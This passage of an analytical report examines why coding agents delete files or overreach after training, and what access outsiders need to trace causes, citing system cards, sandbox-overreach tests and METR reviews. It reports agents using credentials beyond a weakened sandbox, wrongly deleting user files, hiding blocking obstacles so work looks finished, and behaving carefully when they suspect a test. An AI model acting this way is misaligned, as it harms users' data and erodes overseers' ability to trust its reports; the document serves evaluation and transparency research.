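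Sol's score for avoiding overwriting is little help here because OpenAI's test covers changes that a user makes during a task, like those the simulated user made in the earlier Codex training. An agent could learn to respect every such edit without learning to check where a variable points before it deletes a folder.

### Anthropic's tests of reckless actions

Anthropic also measures reckless and destructive actions, both in staged scenarios and by replaying real coding sessions. Like OpenAI's simulation, replay tests a new model on the unclear requests and cluttered folders of real users. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than staged scenarios do.

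One staged test puts the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often it uses credentials or files from outside it. According to a Help Net Security report from November 2026, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop after Mythos 5 is far too large to be noise if the test stayed the same, and it suggests that a developer can greatly reduce this overreach within a few releases.

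It is less certain how much of the drop would carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that recognises a test may behave carefully in it without being more careful elsewhere. The test also measures whether a model stays inside a boundary, so a model with a low score could still make the accidental deletions that Claude Code users reported, where the agent had permission to delete files and chose the wrong ones.

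### Scores that a developer chooses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are the only evidence here that covers leading models doing real work, and some of it is against the companies' interests. On the day it released Sol, before the press reported the deletions, OpenAI published the finding that Sol overreaches more than GPT-5.5. It also advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

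OpenAI decides what to measure and can change the measure between releases. Its severity levels for GPT-5.6 are similar to those in earlier system cards but not directly comparable. OpenAI had also changed its simulation so much since GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had made for that model. Readers can therefore compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 within one card, but can't follow a consistent trend across several.

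The GPT-5.6 card contains little about calibration. Its section on hallucinations reports how often the models make factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, but does not test whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The card also describes training only in general terms. OpenAI states that its models learn through reinforcement learning to reason and to recognise their mistakes, but does not state which tasks it used or how it weighed caution against task completion. The Codex cards' brief account of the simulated user is unusually specific by comparison.

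A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission can harm the user as much as a reckless action, because the work looks finished and nobody checks it.

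OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions in Codex. Prompt changes were also part of the remedy for overwriting in GPT-5.3-Codex and the $HOME error in GPT-5.6. Someone who runs one of these models in another harness may not get that protection.

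## What the openness of a training recipe lets researchers find out

OLMo 3 gave in to users more often after DPO, and researchers traced most of the increase to about half of the data used in that stage. They could do this because the Allen Institute had published the data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO. By contrast, when Codex users lost files because of GPT-5.6, outsiders could only point out that OpenAI had recently trained the model to be more autonomous.

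### Levels of access

Each kind of access makes different questions answerable.

| What outsiders have | A question they can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Answers and actions | How often does the agent delete a file it hasn't opened, and does its stated confidence match its accuracy? |
| Token probabilities | Is the model less sure of its wrong answers, even when its wording is equally confident? |
| Weights | Does the model contain the right answer internally when it gives a wrong one? |
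| Checkpoints between stages | After which stage did the overconfidence or recklessness appear? |
| Training data and code | Which part of that stage caused it? |
| Reward functions and per-step records | Did training reward the behaviour, and when did it start to spread? |

A developer can offer these in almost any combination. It could publish its reward code and keep the weights private, for example.

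Token probabilities can contain information that a model's answers don't. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe an imaginary model that chooses between two equally likely answers, A and B. Its raw score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so it answers A every time and is right half the time. Converted to probabilities, its confidence in A is 88% when A is right and 73% when B is right. Someone who sees these probabilities can correct every error by switching to B whenever confidence in A is below 80%.

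Researchers who have a model's weights can look for information inside it. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of pairings to remember, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the pairings. On the trials that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe trained on its internal activations picked out the right answer 73% of the time. They were interested in these errors because coding agents make ones that look similar. In one set of repair tasks, 27% of failed attempts opened a file that needed changing but never edited it. The study doesn't establish that the two kinds of error have the same cause, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

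Records of individual attempts matter too, because averages can hide the cause of a change. The same researchers tried to repair errors in Pythia, a family of small models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They pushed the 1.4B model's activations towards the answer the probe had found, which repaired 56 of 298 errors at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at the end of pretraining. The probe may have become better at finding the right answer, or the model may have responded differently to the push, but the researchers couldn't tell which because the saved files contain only totals. Similarly, if the logs of a reinforcement learning run give only the average reward at each step, a reader can't see whether the attempts that deleted the wrong files were rewarded.

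### What it would take to explain a destructive agent

Suppose a coding agent deletes files it should have kept more often after a stage of reinforcement learning. To find out why, researchers would need:

1. The checkpoints from just before and just after the stage, and preferably some from within it.
2. The training environments, which include the tasks, files, tools, permissions and instructions. If every file in them was disposable, the agent never had a chance to learn that some files matter.
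3. The code that computes the reward, with any learned judge and any penalties.
4. A rerun of the stage with the suspected cause removed and everything else unchanged.

Researchers would start by testing the checkpoints from just before and just after the training stage on the same 500 cleanup tasks in the same harness. Suppose the rate of wrongful deletions rises from 4% to 10%. The checkpoints differ only by that stage, so something in it caused the increase, unless the difference is due to chance.

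Researchers might then find a possible cause in the environments and the reward code, such as a group of tidying tasks scored only on whether the right files reached the right folders. The records of each attempt would show whether the ones that deleted something else earned as much reward as the careful ones, or more.

That would still be circumstantial evidence, so the rerun matters. Suppose the researchers replace the tidying tasks with unrelated ones, and the new agent makes wrongful deletions on 5% of the test tasks. The tidying tasks then seem to explain about five of the six points. With 500 test tasks per agent, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 5% is about 1.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers should also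 repeat the original stage, because the agent samples different attempts in each run, and two runs of the same recipe can therefore produce agents that behave differently.

Researchers should also check that the new agent still finishes its work. Another rerun could keep the tidying tasks but subtract points for each lost file. If that alone brought the rate back to 4%, the problem would be the reward, not the subject matter of the tasks. Either result would apply only to the one starting checkpoint. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so the same training stage might have little effect on an agent that almost never deletes unread files.

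Blank and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on OLMo 3's preference training, and their results show why reading the data can't replace rerunning the training. They used an established method, which had worked on other behaviours, to find the examples responsible for the model's tendency to give in. Filtering out up to 60,000 preference pairs barely reduced the tendency, but reversing the preferred and rejected answers almost eliminated it. For Tülu 3, they couldn't calculate how strongly the preferred and rejected answers should have pushed the model towards agreement, because the data doesn't specify which model wrote each answer.

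Reruns also cost money. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training OLMo 3 Think 32B would cost $2.75 million at market prices, using 1,024 high-end processors for 56 days. Post-training took about nine of those days, which would cost about $440,000 if it used the whole cluster. Rerunning a single stage for the 7B model should cost much less, which is one reason most research on these recipes uses the small versions.

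### What developers publish

OLMo 3 comes closest to meeting every requirement on the list. The release includes the checkpoints, data and code for every stage, along with the evaluation code and training logs. Its post-training data has separate sets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha used checkpoints from individual steps of the version trained with reinforcement learning on code, starting directly from the pretrained model. Checkpoints like these let outsiders follow how a behaviour changes during training.

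The pretraining data matters even to researchers who study only reinforcement learning. If test questions leaked into it, a model can improve by recalling their answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which this made meaningless rewards look as effective as correct ones, so they removed overlaps between their reinforcement learning data and the earlier training data. Without that check, a researcher could mistake the effect of remembered answers on accuracy or confidence for an effect of the reward.

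OLMo 3 lacks reinforcement learning on tasks where an agent could do lasting damage. Some other releases include environments for agents. Prime Intellect published its training environments, some of them for software engineering, with INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, and Nvidia released a library of environments with Nemotron 3 a month later. Like DR Tulu, INTELLECT-3 starts from another company's open-weight model, so its earliest training is not public. The usual goal in such environments is also to pass tests or find an answer, so an outsider would have to add valuable files and a way to check whether they were lost.

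Developers of commercial models disclose far less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card covers data and training in two general paragraphs. The one on data lists broad sources, such as public web pages and material from users, and describes how the company filters them. The section on destructive actions doesn't describe the tasks or reward used to train the model against overwriting, or compare the model with a version that lacked this training. Outsiders have none of the four items on the list for this model.

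Companies sometimes disclose more about their training mistakes than about their methods. According to Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. These details can suggest causes to investigate, but researchers still need the checkpoints to test them.

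The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures openness more broadly by scoring companies out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score doesn't guarantee that a company has published the particular reward or checkpoint that a researcher needs.

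The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers both pretraining and post-training, but it deals with where the data came from, not how the developer scored the model's attempts. Developers must also keep technical documentation on their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. This documentation is much closer to what someone investigating a destructive agent would need, but developers must provide it to regulators on request, not to the public, and most free and open-source models are exempt from the requirement.

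### The case against full openness

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Each reason applies more strongly to some materials than to others. Releasing the weights of a highly capable model could be dangerous, because anyone who has them can train away its refusals. Code that penalizes a model for deleting a user's files is hard to misuse, but the code and the environments it runs in may still be valuable to a competitor, because good environments take a lot of work to build.

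Openness can also make tests easier to game. Once a developer publishes a test of destructive actions, later models from any developer may be trained on it, and a better score may no longer reflect better behaviour. This is a good reason to keep test tasks private, but not to hide the training data, which outsiders would search for signs that a model had seen the test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders already have trouble telling whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

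Cotra's main argument for openness is that the science is too young for anyone to rely on private assurances. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In her view, nobody can develop sound safety standards while outsiders have to rely on expert judgment instead of seeing the evidence. The same reasoning applies to calibration and caution, where studies of the same behaviour often disagree until someone examines how each team measured it.

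A developer could answer some of these questions without publishing a recipe. For example, OpenAI could report how often two versions of GPT-5.6 overwrite data, one trained for autonomy and one not. The comparison would reveal little to competitors, but readers would have to trust that OpenAI ran it fairly.

### Outside reviewers with private access

Independent reviewers can supply some of that trust. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These reviews concern catastrophic harm, not calibration or accidental deletions, but they show how much outside reviewers can establish when given private access.

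*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was unlikely as of July 2026. The METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

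Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reading the private version changed one judgement, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker.

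The reviewers could not determine what training had done. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Readers who have only the report can judge whether the argument is sound, but can't examine the rewards or rerun a stage. METR (2026) had a related problem in an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to an unredacted version, and its main disagreement was over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

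Anthropic has since widened METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in those categories.

The first results, in November, show both the value and the drawback of this arrangement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low and thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider could hardly have reached that second conclusion from public documents. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in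 October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning themselves.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be one, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are stronger reasons to want several reviewers and a legal right of access than to abandon private review, because without it we would have only the developer's word for most commercial models.

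Private reviewers could also run the experiment on a destructive agent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged that embedded evaluators will help to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. A reviewer with both checkpoints, the reward code and enough computing power for a rerun could publish the three deletion rates and keep the recipe secret. The METR reviews discussed here do not report such a rerun. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as cautioning that evaluators who test a model without its harness may miss much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

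### Why open recipes may not represent commercial agents

If private access stays limited, most causal evidence will come from open recipes, and it may not carry over to commercial agents. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning covers maths, code, instruction-following and chat, whereas commercial coding agents also train on long tasks with tools. A stage that makes a small model overconfident about trivia could have a different effect on a larger one that can look things up. Recklessness that emerges only from training on long autonomous tasks won't appear in a model that never trained on them.

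The stages of an open recipe also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning late in OLMo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for later stages, so the pretrained checkpoint has already learned something about how an assistant behaves. Comparing that checkpoint with the SFT version won't show any change in confidence or caution that those examples caused.

Open recipes rely heavily on models whose training is closed, such as GPT-4o for Tülu 3 and Qwen3 for OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo 3's readiness to give in to the Qwen3 answers it was trained on. They couldn't use the same approach to explain why Qwen3-32B gives in so easily, because Alibaba has not released that model's pretrained version or its training data and rewards.
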